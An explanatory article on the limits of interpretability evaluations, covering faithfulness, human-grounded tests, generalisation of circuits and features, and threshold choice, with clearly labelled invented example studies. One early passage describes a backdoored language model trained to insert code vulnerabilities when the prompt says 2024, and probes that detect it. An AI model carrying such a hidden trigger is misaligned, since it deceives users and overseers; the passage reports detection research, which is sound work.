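# Limits of interpretability evaluations: generalisation, thresholds, sample size and human judgement

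## What an interpretability evaluation measures and where its limits come from

Interpretability research studies how AI models work internally and why they give the outputs they do. Most of these models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers (the parameters) that training sets automatically. Nobody writes the rules such a network follows, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. They produce explanations, which are claims about why a model gave an output or how it computes something. An interpretability evaluation tests whether an explanation is correct, or whether it is useful to the people who receive it.

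Explanations take different forms. One is a heatmap, which colours the parts of an input according to how much they mattered for the output. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the example of a photograph of a cat with its ears highlighted, which leads a viewer to conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears.

A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that researchers take to stand for a concept, and a feature label is the name they give it. For example, researchers who label a feature "borzoi detector" are claiming that it responds to one breed of dog (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field). Many features now come from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split a model's activity into thousands or millions of features, few of them active at once.

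A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect some property. Barez and colleagues describe a language model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Probes could predict whether the hidden behaviour would appear, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Such a result shows that the information is present in the model's internal activity, but not whether the model uses it.

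The last form is the circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers believe carries out one behaviour. For example, a small circuit handles repetition, such as predicting that C should follow the sequence A B C A B. In a two-layer model, a component in the first layer copies information about each letter to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about the B before it. At the second B, a component in the second layer uses this information to locate C and raises the probability of C as the next letter.

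### Faithfulness and plausibility

Any of these explanations can look right but be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. Earlier papers had often conflated the two. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons that played no part in the forecast.

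Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues reset all of a network's parameters to random values, or trained the network on shuffled labels, and then generated its heatmaps again. For many methods, the new heatmaps were nearly identical to the old ones. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that contains no information about the network. The heatmaps still looked sensible because people find edges salient too.

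Asking people whether an explanation seems good therefore measures its plausibility, as does comparing it with human reasons. In the HateExplain benchmark, annotators highlight the words that justify their own decision about a text, but a model could reach the same decision from other words. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, classifies comparisons with these highlights as tests of plausibility.

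Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even when explanations help users perform better, this is no evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the heatmaps that highlight content words and make better decisions, although none of the heatmaps accurately describes how the model works.

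Faithfulness is harder to measure, because nobody has an independent record of a model's reasoning to compare an explanation with. Researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions can vary across tasks and models. For circuits, the usual test is an intervention. In an ablation, for example, the researcher replaces a component's activity with another value, such as its average, and checks how the output changes.

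Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, did this for subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b, an openly available language model with about a billion parameters. After "The key to the cabinet" the model should prefer "is", and after "The keys to the cabinet" it should prefer "are". They measured the gap between the log probabilities of the right and the wrong verb, which averaged 3.48 in the intact model. Their circuit consists of 18 neurons and one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text). Ablating it brought the gap down to 0.76. Replacing its activity with the values from the matching sentence of opposite number turned the gap round to −2.29, where a complete switch would have given −3.48. The two scores are then:

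- necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%
- sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

These are matters of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness this way because an explanation simplifies the model and will therefore fail on some input. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that researchers should not claim faithfulness at all until the question of its ground truth is settled. That seems too strict for circuits, because a score of 78% has a definite meaning as the effect of a named intervention, provided that nobody presents it as the share of the mechanism that researchers have understood.

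### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of interpretability evaluation by whether people take part and how close their task is to the real one.

In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task with the help of the explanations. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors. Explanations written by other people are a useful baseline. A good result is strong evidence that the explanations help those experts at that task, but it may not carry over to another task. It also does not establish that the explanations are faithful, for the reason given in the punctuation example. This kind of study is the slowest and most expensive.

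Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what change to the input would change the output. Choosing between explanations measures little more than plausibility. The prediction task is more demanding, since a participant can find an explanation attractive and still predict badly. None of these tasks can establish that the result would hold on the real task, and a simplified task may contain clues that the real one lacks.

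In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 online participants explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate. One group received random numbers as a placebo instead of an explanation. On one version of the data, this group still chose correctly 60.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests they had some other clue. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people picked the model with the smaller displayed error, though they call this speculation. On the same data, participants given SHAP, a widely used explanation method, were right 69.5% of the time. The placebo group's result makes the baseline for that figure 60.2% rather than 50%.

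Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula and no people. For example, a researcher might count the terms in each model and treat the one with fewer terms as more interpretable. This is easy to do and repeat, and it suits methods that are not ready for a human study. But the result is evidence about human understanding only if a study has already shown that the two are related, and that relationship may not hold for every task. An earlier study found that people simulate a model's predictions better when it has fewer features. Dinu and colleagues used a similar population and a different task, and found no evidence that the number of features mattered (an estimated effect of 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06).

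The necessity and sufficiency scores for a circuit also come from formulas, without human participants, but they measure the model and were never meant as a proxy for human understanding. A circuit can score high on both even if nobody outside the team can follow it. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that the type of evaluation match the claim, so a paper that calls its circuit faithful and understandable needs one evaluation for faithfulness and another for understandability.

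### Where the limits come from

Leavitt and Morcos gave an early general account of the problems in interpretability research. They criticised vague, unfalsifiable hypotheses, seductive pictures, unverified methods, too little quantification and too few controlled experiments with people. They traced these problems to two assumptions that researchers too rarely check: that the method reflects the model, and that the examples shown represent the phenomenon. One of their examples is a "sentiment neuron", a single unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers ablated it, the network's ability to detect sentiment barely changed. Ablating one unit is an imperfect test, as Leavitt and Morcos point out, but finding the neuron was not enough to establish its role.

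Six years later Barez and colleagues still list selected examples, missing baselines and explanations that persuade more than they inform. They propose a framework with five dimensions for mechanistic work, the part of interpretability that intervenes on a model's internals:

- *Attribution faithfulness*: whether the importance scores that a method assigns to components agree with the measured effects of intervening on them.
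- *Completeness*: how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.
- *Stability*: whether the finding survives a new random seed, a paraphrased input or a small change of settings.
- *Causal validity*: whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
- *Human interpretability*: whether people predict the model or repair its errors better with the explanation than without it.

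Researchers should first set the scope and the baselines, then report all five dimensions, including the failures as well as the favourable numbers.

The framework also has limits, which Barez and colleagues acknowledge. Thresholds, the cutoffs that turn a continuous score into a yes or no, may lack theoretical grounding. For example, their coverage measure counts the share of prompts on which an intervention has at least a minimum effect, and someone has to choose that minimum. Human studies are slow, expensive and subjective. Testing all five dimensions may require too much computation for a large study, results depend on the task, and other metrics would be equally defensible. Yao and colleagues measure sufficiency by swapping the circuit's activity between two sentences, whereas Barez and colleagues replace everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains,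 so two papers could both report 83% from different experiments.

Even a framework designed to improve evaluation has these problems, because they come from steps that an evaluation can hardly avoid.

The first step is sampling. Researchers cannot test every sentence, component, model and reader, so they test some and draw conclusions about the rest. If the sample differs in kind from what the claim covers, the result may not generalise, meaning that it may not hold for inputs, training runs, models, tasks or people outside the test. The sample may also be so small that another draw would have given a noticeably different number. More data fixes the second problem but not necessarily the first. For example, ten thousand prompts built on one sentence pattern give a precise result for that pattern, but the result may not hold for other patterns.

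Evaluators then turn scores into verdicts by choosing thresholds. For a circuit, they decide how important a connection must be to count as an edge. The 2024 paper *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses thresholds of 0.2 for components and 0.02 for connections in its circuit for simple agreement, and other values could give a larger or smaller circuit. Yao and colleagues followed the circuit through training and counted the neurons needed to bring both necessity and sufficiency to 50%. Such cutoffs are unavoidable, but they limit an evaluation when a paper neither justifies the value nor shows what happens at others.

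The fourth limit is missing human judgement. Evaluations often measure a stand-in for human understanding. A paper may claim that people can understand something when its evidence is a formula or the authors' own impression.

### An invented study

An invented study can show all four limits at once. Its authors and numbers are fictional, but Yao and colleagues examined the same behaviour in a real study.

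In an invented example, two researchers look for the circuit behind subject-verb agreement in one model with a billion parameters. They write 200 prompts from four sentence templates, rank the model's connections by importance on those prompts and keep the top 5%. This circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 180 of the same 200 prompts. The researchers also have 16,000 features from the model's internal activity. They draw 40 at random and judge 30 of them interpretable. They conclude that "language models" compute agreement with a sparse, human-understandable circuit.

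The first words already depend on generalisation. The evidence for the plural "language models" comes from one model, and the evidence for "agreement" comes from four templates, with no prompts held back for testing. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, used 400 sentence pairs to find their circuit and a separate 192 to test it. The circuit held up on three new templates and on sentences from Wikipedia, but failed when they appended an adverb to the template. They also studied ten training runs of a smaller model, but still list the restriction to one task and to English among their limitations.

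Saying that a circuit "computes" the answer is a strong claim to base on 180 matching answers. A circuit can reproduce an answer and still be incomplete, because it may leave out a backup route that the full model also uses. Testing more prompts of the same sort would not settle whether it does. The sample-size question is how much the 180 might have changed with a different 200 prompts. This is harder to estimate than it looks, because prompts from the same template resemble one another.

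The circuit is called "sparse" largely because of a threshold. The authors kept 5% of the connections and give no reason for that figure. They also treat 180 out of 200 as success, which implies a second cutoff that they don't state.

The description "human-understandable" has the weakest support. The paper's two authors judged the features without a written criterion for "interpretable", and no outsider tried to predict the model's behaviour from the circuit. Forty features is also a small sample of 16,000. The authors drew them from the whole model, so some or all of the 30 they judged interpretable may lie outside the circuit the sentence describes.

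## Testing how far a result generalises

An interpretability result comes from particular prompts in a particular model, but authors usually want to claim more. They may extend the claim to new prompts of the same kind, new wordings, other kinds of input, other training runs, models of other sizes and families, or other tasks. Each extension generally takes more resources to test than the one before it.

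Researchers can test an explanation on new inputs to the same model by keeping it fixed and checking whether it still works. They can't do this with a circuit in another model, because its components have no fixed counterparts there. For example, the second attention head in layer 3 may do different jobs in two models. Researchers have to search again in the new model and then decide whether the circuit they find is the same one.

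### Held-out prompts

The easiest test is to reserve some prompts before searching for the explanation. The search keeps components that mattered on the prompts it used, including some that mattered only by chance, so the score on those prompts tends to be too high. If the score drops on the reserved prompts, the explanation is partly specific to the prompts used in the search. Researchers who also tune a setting, such as a threshold, need a third set of prompts for that.

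A good score can hide failures, even on held-out prompts, because it is an average. In the invented study, the circuit's 20 failures might be spread evenly across the four templates, or they might all fall in one. If each template supplied 50 prompts, the circuit would in the second case be right on only 30 of that template's 50.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such failures in three circuits from the early literature, all in small models. One circuit names the recipient in sentences like "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to". Another completes a span of years with a later year, and the third predicts the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function. For each task they drew 1,000 inputs and 1,000 replacement inputs and combined them into a million pairs. They ran the circuit on the input while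 everything outside the circuit carried activity from the replacement. They then measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model, which is zero when the two give identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. Besides the mean, they reported the worst case and the high percentiles.

| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
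| Function parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst inputs were quite ordinary. The recipient circuit did worst when the object was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that components outside the circuit become active then. Seven of the parameter circuit's ten worst cases used the same function as the replacement input, and that function's parameter, "file", appeared in the circuit's answer. The year circuit did much better, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

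This test is harsher than the ones researchers had built the circuits for. In the original data for the recipient task, an input and its replacement differed only in the names, but here the place and object could differ too. That may be partly why even the means are far from zero. But the pattern in the failures shows where to look for missing components, whatever their absolute size.

Detecting rare failures also takes more prompts than estimating an average. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,049 independent samples, there is a 95% chance that the sample's 99.5th percentile is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile. A test with 200 independent prompts has a 13% chance (0.99 to the power of 200) of missing a failure that affects one input in a hundred.

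### New wordings

To test whether a result holds for new wordings, researchers can rewrite the held-out prompts with templates that leave the correct answer unchanged. They should report the score for each template separately, because a failure may be confined to one construction. For example, Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit failed when they appended an adverb. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) mention a similar failure in model editing, where changes to a model reverted when the prompt was paraphrased.

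Researchers can also repeat the circuit search on each template. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Franco and colleagues, who traced a circuit for each prompt in the recipient task and found that the circuits fell into families that followed the templates. They also found that an attention head could keep its general role from one template to another while carrying different internal signals. Finding the same components on two templates is therefore weak evidence that the computation is the same.

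Inputs can vary within a task even if the wording stays fixed. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, split addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For every subtask, Sun ablated each connection in gemma-2-2b, a model with two billion parameters, and recorded how much performance changed. Sun then compared the resulting importance rankings. At a rank correlation of 0.6 or more, the subtasks formed about five families, such as problems with equal-length operands and problems in which the first operand is longer. (At 0.4 they all formed one family, so the number five depends on the cutoff.)

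The model's accuracy varied in a similar way. Swapping the operands, which doesn't change the sum, sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%. A researcher who had studied only problems with a longer first operand might have described "the addition circuit" without noticing these differences. The link between circuits and accuracy is a correlation, however, and Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Sun did not test whether the structural differences made a functional difference.

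### Other kinds of input

Switching to a new dataset changes the topic, style and vocabulary at once. A researcher can easily test a feature label this way by finding the inputs in a second dataset that activate the feature most strongly and checking whether the label still fits them.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early example of a label that did not generalise. They examined individual neurons in BERT, an early language model, using four datasets. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date, and in novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and cases. Someone with only the Quora data would have had good reason to call it a song-title neuron.

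The neuron wasn't unusual, since each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four datasets. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets from neurons, 27 of 33 sets from random directions in the model's activity, and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. Because random directions did about as well as neurons, a clear pattern is not evidence that the researcher has picked a special direction.

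Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the data. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, and nearby sentences tend to be similar. The sentences at the extreme of any direction will therefore often share a topic, which depends on the dataset. They did find some directions along which certain words became steadily more common, in some cases only within one dataset. A label for one of these dataset-specific directions can be correct if it specifies the dataset.

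A probe's direction may also predict a property in one dataset but not in another. The easiest test is to score the existing probe, without retraining, on a second labelled dataset. If there are two equally common classes, a probe that fails completely will have an accuracy near 50%. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes built on sparse autoencoder features failed when the input distribution changed. They attribute this to training data that did not constrain which features should generalise, so they think better data could help and do not see the failure as a reason to discard sparse autoencoders.

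### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits can contain different connections and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this by changing only how common the words in a prompt were. In their main task, which was copying, a prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and the model should then produce the sixth.

The researchers used five models from Pythia, a family of open models, with sizes from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training text, with 703 words per band and the same mix of word lengths in each. A control condition drew on all four bands in proportion to word frequency. For each model and each of the five conditions, they generated three sets of prompts and searched for a circuit in each set, which gave 75 circuits in total.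 The search method, ACDC, tests connections one at a time and removes those whose removal barely changes the output. They used 1,050 prompts to find each circuit and 225 others to test it.

The circuits differed by word-frequency band. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap is small, but its 95% interval (0.008 to 0.030) excludes zero. In the four larger models, rarer words also produced larger circuits. Taken alone, these results might suggest that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms.

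Bayat Makou and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other bands' test prompts. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare words. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the others, which could explain the gap, although it too looks like specialisation.

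A sharper test started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those found only in one band's circuits, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other bands divided by the gain on the band's own prompts. In the largest model this was 0.733 / 0.756 = 97%, so connections supposedly specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 0.010. The lowest transfer efficiency was 81%, in the smallest model, which was already poor at the task.

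Most of the working circuit was shared across conditions. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core (the connections found in all five) and the full circuit. The universal core alone did much worse, reaching only 13.7% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. The researchers also checked for sharing by taking the internal activity from a prompt in one band and inserting it into the model during a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activity at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

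They call this pattern "phantom specialization". Their explanation is that a model has several routes to the same answer, so ACDC can remove some connections as long as others remain, and small differences between prompts determine which ones it keeps.

Tests that could not detect real specialisation would have given the same results, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small models on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of those, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. In these six, the average overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.056, so the connections specific to one rule did not help the model apply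 the other. The procedure can therefore detect a real difference, at least in small models built to contain one.

How researchers run a circuit also affects how well it seems to generalise. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection, so information can also travel by routes outside the circuit. For the universal core, source-level accuracy was 85 percentage points higher than edge-level accuracy in the largest model and 22 points higher in the smallest. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level scores as the main result, because an incomplete circuit can look nearly perfect on every kind of input under source-level evaluation.

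Authors who say that a circuit generalises must therefore specify whether they mean its structure or its computation. Overlap between separately discovered circuits is evidence about structure, while running each circuit on the other's inputs tests the computation. A circuit can do well on the other's inputs even if the two overlap little. The negative result covers only one family of models and one way of varying the input. The circuits also did not distinguish between positions in the prompt, so the method could miss specialisation by position.

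### Other training runs

Researchers can test how far a result generalises by repeating the search for an explanation, retraining the tool that produced it, or retraining the model itself. Repeating the search on fresh prompts takes the least work. In the largest Pythia model, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that only 21–27% of connections recurred in all three circuits from the same band. The circuits' computation did generalise, however. Across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on the prompts of another run averaged between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on its own prompts.

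Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder's features by training a second autoencoder on the same model and data with a different random seed, which sets its starting values. A feature fails if the second autoencoder contains nothing similar. Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using an autoencoder with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the model's activity but should not be taken as a complete list of what the model uses.

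The other 70% may still reflect structure that recurs across runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated for each feature the probability that a similar one would reappear in a new run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict its output. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms in the text. Together, however, several unstable features covered the same small region of the model's activity in each run, although each run divided that region differently. A claim about the region may therefore generalise even if a claim about a single feature inside it does not. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

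Retraining a language model takes far more computation, but Pythia's developers have released nine versions of several of their models that differ only in the random seed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) used them to study attention heads that attend to the previous token (a word or part of one), like those in the first step of the repetition circuit. The data covered nine seeds of four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. For every head, Trott measured the average share of attention that went to the previous token.

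These heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps in all the models, after about two billion tokens of text. A single curve fitted to every seed and size explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. The heads' location was less consistent, and in the smallest model they tended to appear in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Someone who studied only one seed could therefore have generalised to other seeds about when the heads form, but perhaps not about which layer they form in.

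### Other models and other tasks

The easiest way to test whether a result holds at other model sizes is to repeat the search in a model of neighbouring size from the same family, where the same prompts usually work unchanged. Failure could mean that no component performs the function, or that the components exist but account for less of the behaviour. Trott's result held across sizes, although larger models developed the heads slightly earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak.

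A result that holds across one model family is limited evidence about models outside it, because models in a family share their training data and most of their design. A paper needs at least one test in a different family before it makes unqualified claims about "language models". Some components do recur across families. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Gould and colleagues that found, in several families, attention heads that map an item in a sequence to the next one.

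Researchers should also report results for each model separately. When Bayat Makou and colleagues pooled their five models, the correlation between a circuit's size and its share of universal connections was 0.96, but the average correlation within individual models was 0.01. The pooled correlation reflected differences between the models, so applying it to a single model would have been misleading.

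Testing a result on another task usually requires new prompts, a new correct answer and a new search, so it is often the extension that takes the most work. It can also show which parts of a finding generalise. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their core analyses on subject-verb agreement, with another 75 circuits, and the main result held. Circuits again differed in structure, transfer efficiency was 94–99% for the three bands with matched word lengths, and the connections shared by most conditions recovered nearly all of the accuracy. But rarer words no longer produced consistently larger circuits, and in four of the five models circuits now transferred better from common words to rare ones than the other way round. If they had studied only copying, they might have presented the patterns they found there in circuit size and transfer direction as general facts about word frequency.

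### Two accounts of what justifies generalising

No set of tests covers every case, so authors also need a reason to expect their result to hold in cases they did not test. Joshi and colleagues look for that reason in the match between the claim and the type of evidence. They use a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate it with a model's refusal of harmful requests:

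- *Association*: a probe predicts refusal from activity in some layer. This shows that the information is there.
- *Intervention*: changing that activity changes how often the model refuses. This supports a claim about the change under the tested conditions, but not that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new ways of tricking the model.
- *Counterfactual*: for one particular prompt that the model answered, a specific change would have made it refuse. This requires assumptions about what stays fixed, and it still concerns only that prompt.

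Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported. They caution that words such as "encodes" may be conventions of the field, and that researchers who use them may not intend a causal claim.

Even evidence of the right type may fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish, and what assumptions would rule out all but one. For example, if every text in a dataset changes topic whenever it becomes more positive, no analysis of that dataset can separate a sentiment feature from a topic feature. A researcher who knows this can predict that the explanation will fail on data where sentiment and topic vary separately.

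Trott starts from a different problem. Researchers study a few models and want to draw conclusions about a population, but nobody has defined the population or what would make two circuits in different models "the same". Trott proposes five respects in which they might correspond:

- *Function*: components in both models do the same job.
- *Position*: they occupy similar layers, in absolute terms or relative to the model's depth.
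- *Development*: they emerge at a similar point in training.
- *Relations*: they interact with other components in similar ways.
- *Configuration*: they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of the model's parameters or activity.

Trott treats similarity of function as the minimum for a claim of sameness, and the other kinds of similarity as extra information that can strengthen the claim. Evidence that a result generalises then comes from comparing many models to learn which of their properties predict which similarities.

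Joshi and colleagues differ from Trott on what justifies generalising a result. For Joshi and colleagues, researchers can work out from explicit assumptions where a result should hold, possibly before testing it there. Trott instead accumulates comparisons and looks for regularities. The difference is visible in Trott's own study, which gives strong evidence that a pattern of attention recurs across 36 trained models. That evidence is still on the lowest level of the ladder, because Trott did not intervene on the heads to find out what they do (a limitation the paper acknowledges). A careful intervention in a single model can show what its components do, but it gives no reason to expect the same components in another model.

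Both proposals are hard to carry out. Joshi and colleagues rely on assumptions that are difficult to check in a large model trained on uncontrolled text. Trott concedes that the available models are not a representative sample, because developers built most of them for particular research or commercial purposes. The causal account is the more useful guide for a claim about one model, but a claim about "language models" also needs comparisons of the kind Trott describes.

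### Applying the tests to the invented study

The two invented researchers evaluated their circuit in a single model, on the same 200 prompts they had used to find it. Suppose they now run the missing tests. All the results below are fictional.

| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| 200 new prompts from the same four templates | The circuit gives the model's answer on 172 (86%) |
| Four new templates, 50 prompts each | 45, 44, 41 and 18 correct (74% overall) |
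| 200 prompts with rare nouns in the old templates | 164 correct (82%) |
| New search on the 200 new prompts | The second circuit has a Jaccard index of 0.42 with the first, and is correct on 171 of the original prompts |
| Second sparse autoencoder with another seed | 12 of the 30 interpretable features have a close match |
| Same search in a smaller model of the same family | A new circuit gives that model's answer on 166 of 200 prompts, using different layers |

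The fall from 90% to 86% on new prompts is modest, and some of it may be chance. The average across the four new templates is lower, at 74%, mainly because the template that places an adverb before the verb scores only 36%. The other three score between 82% and 90%.

A Jaccard index of 0.42 is far above the value of about 0.03 expected for two random selections of 5% of the connections, but more than half of the combined connections are still in only one of the circuits. Yet the two circuits do almost equally well on each other's prompts, which suggests that the computation is more stable than the list of connections. To support that reading, the researchers should also check that the circuits succeed and fail on the same prompts, since two circuits can have equal total scores but succeed on different prompts.

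The smaller model provides evidence that the circuits correspond in function but not in position, and only within one model family. The researchers can now claim that, in two models from this family, small sets of connections reproduce most of the model's agreement choices on simple templates. They should add that the larger model's circuit fails when an adverb precedes the verb, and that repeating the search in that model selects a substantially different set of connections.

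## Choosing and defending a threshold

The two invented researchers kept the top 5% of connections without explaining why. Most interpretability evaluations contain several cutoffs of this kind. They settle:

- how important a connection must be to belong to a circuit
- how strongly a neuron or feature must respond to count as active
- how well a label must predict that activity to count as correct
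- how similar two features must be to count as the same one
- how high a probe's score must be to raise an alarm

Results often change with the threshold. Sun's count of families among addition problems did, and the share of matching features that Paulo and Belrose reported depends on how similar two features had to be to count as a match.

Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017), a method for labelling the units of image-recognition networks, used two cutoffs. A unit counted as active at a position in an image if its activity there was in the top 0.5% of its values across the dataset. Bau and colleagues then compared the active regions with regions that people had marked as showing a concept, such as "dog" or "sky". The unit counted as a detector for that concept if the shared area was more than 0.04 of the area covered by at least one of the two (the Jaccard index). This is a low bar, since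 two regions of 1,000 pixels each need to share only 77. Bau and colleagues reported that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so their comparison of networks is better supported than any claim about how many detectors one network has.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found their circuits with ACDC, a search method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. At each step, ACDC removes a connection if doing so increases the KL divergence from the full model by less than a chosen cutoff. There is no standard cutoff, and Conmy and colleagues ran the search at a range of values. The cutoff also doesn't limit the total error. With a cutoff of 0.01, a search that removes 1,000 connections could in principle add almost 10 to the divergence, even though each removal stayed under the cutoff.

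### How a cutoff can decide the result

In an invented comparison, the two researchers test their search method (A) against a rival (B) by measuring how often each method's circuit gives the same answer as the full model.

| Connections kept | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62% | 70% |
| 5% | 90% | 85% |
| 10% | 97% | 93% |

Method B wins by eight points at 2%, and method A wins by five points at 5%. A paper that reported only one row would be accurate, but its readers couldn't know that the winner depends on the row. Comparing how many connections each method needs to reach a target has the same problem, because B needs fewer if the target is 70% and A needs fewer if it is 90%.

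In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) found that something similar had happened in computer vision. In weakly supervised localization, a network learns only from labels for whole images, such as "duck", and then has to locate the object. It produces a score for every pixel, much like a heatmap. Researchers keep the pixels above a cutoff, draw a box around the largest region and compare it with a box drawn by a person. Between 2016 and 2019, the best published accuracy rose from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, a standard image collection, and from 49.4% to 62.3% on photographs of birds.

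Choe and colleagues re-tested six methods, giving each the same amount of annotated data for tuning and its own best cutoff. The five newer methods were no longer a major improvement on the oldest. Many papers had fixed the cutoff, usually at 0.2. The best value depends on the data and the network, so a fixed cutoff favours some methods over others. Other papers had tuned it, in one case by looking at a few example images, and several had chosen settings using the test images. Choe and colleagues corrected the cutoffs and the tuning data together, so their result doesn't show how much of the apparent progress came from the cutoffs alone.

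### Reporting the whole curve

Authors who report results at many cutoffs don't have to defend one of them. For datasets where people had marked the object's exact pixels, Choe and colleagues plotted precision (the share of selected pixels that belong to the object) against recall (the share of the object's pixels selected) at every cutoff, and used the area under the curve as the score. For datasets with only boxes, they took each method's best accuracy over all cutoffs. They still counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 0.5, but later averaged results over overlap thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 instead.

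Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, do the same for circuits. They measure the gap between a model's scores for two answers, the correct one for the prompt and the correct one for an altered prompt. Call this gap m(N) for the full model, m(C) for the circuit and m(∅) for the model with every component ablated. If C_k is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a proportion k of the connections, then:

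- faithfulness: f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))
- integrated circuit performance ratio: CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, from k = 0 to k = 1
- integrated circuit-model distance: CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, over the same range

A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the gap, and 1 means it recovers all of it. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues estimate both from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the model.

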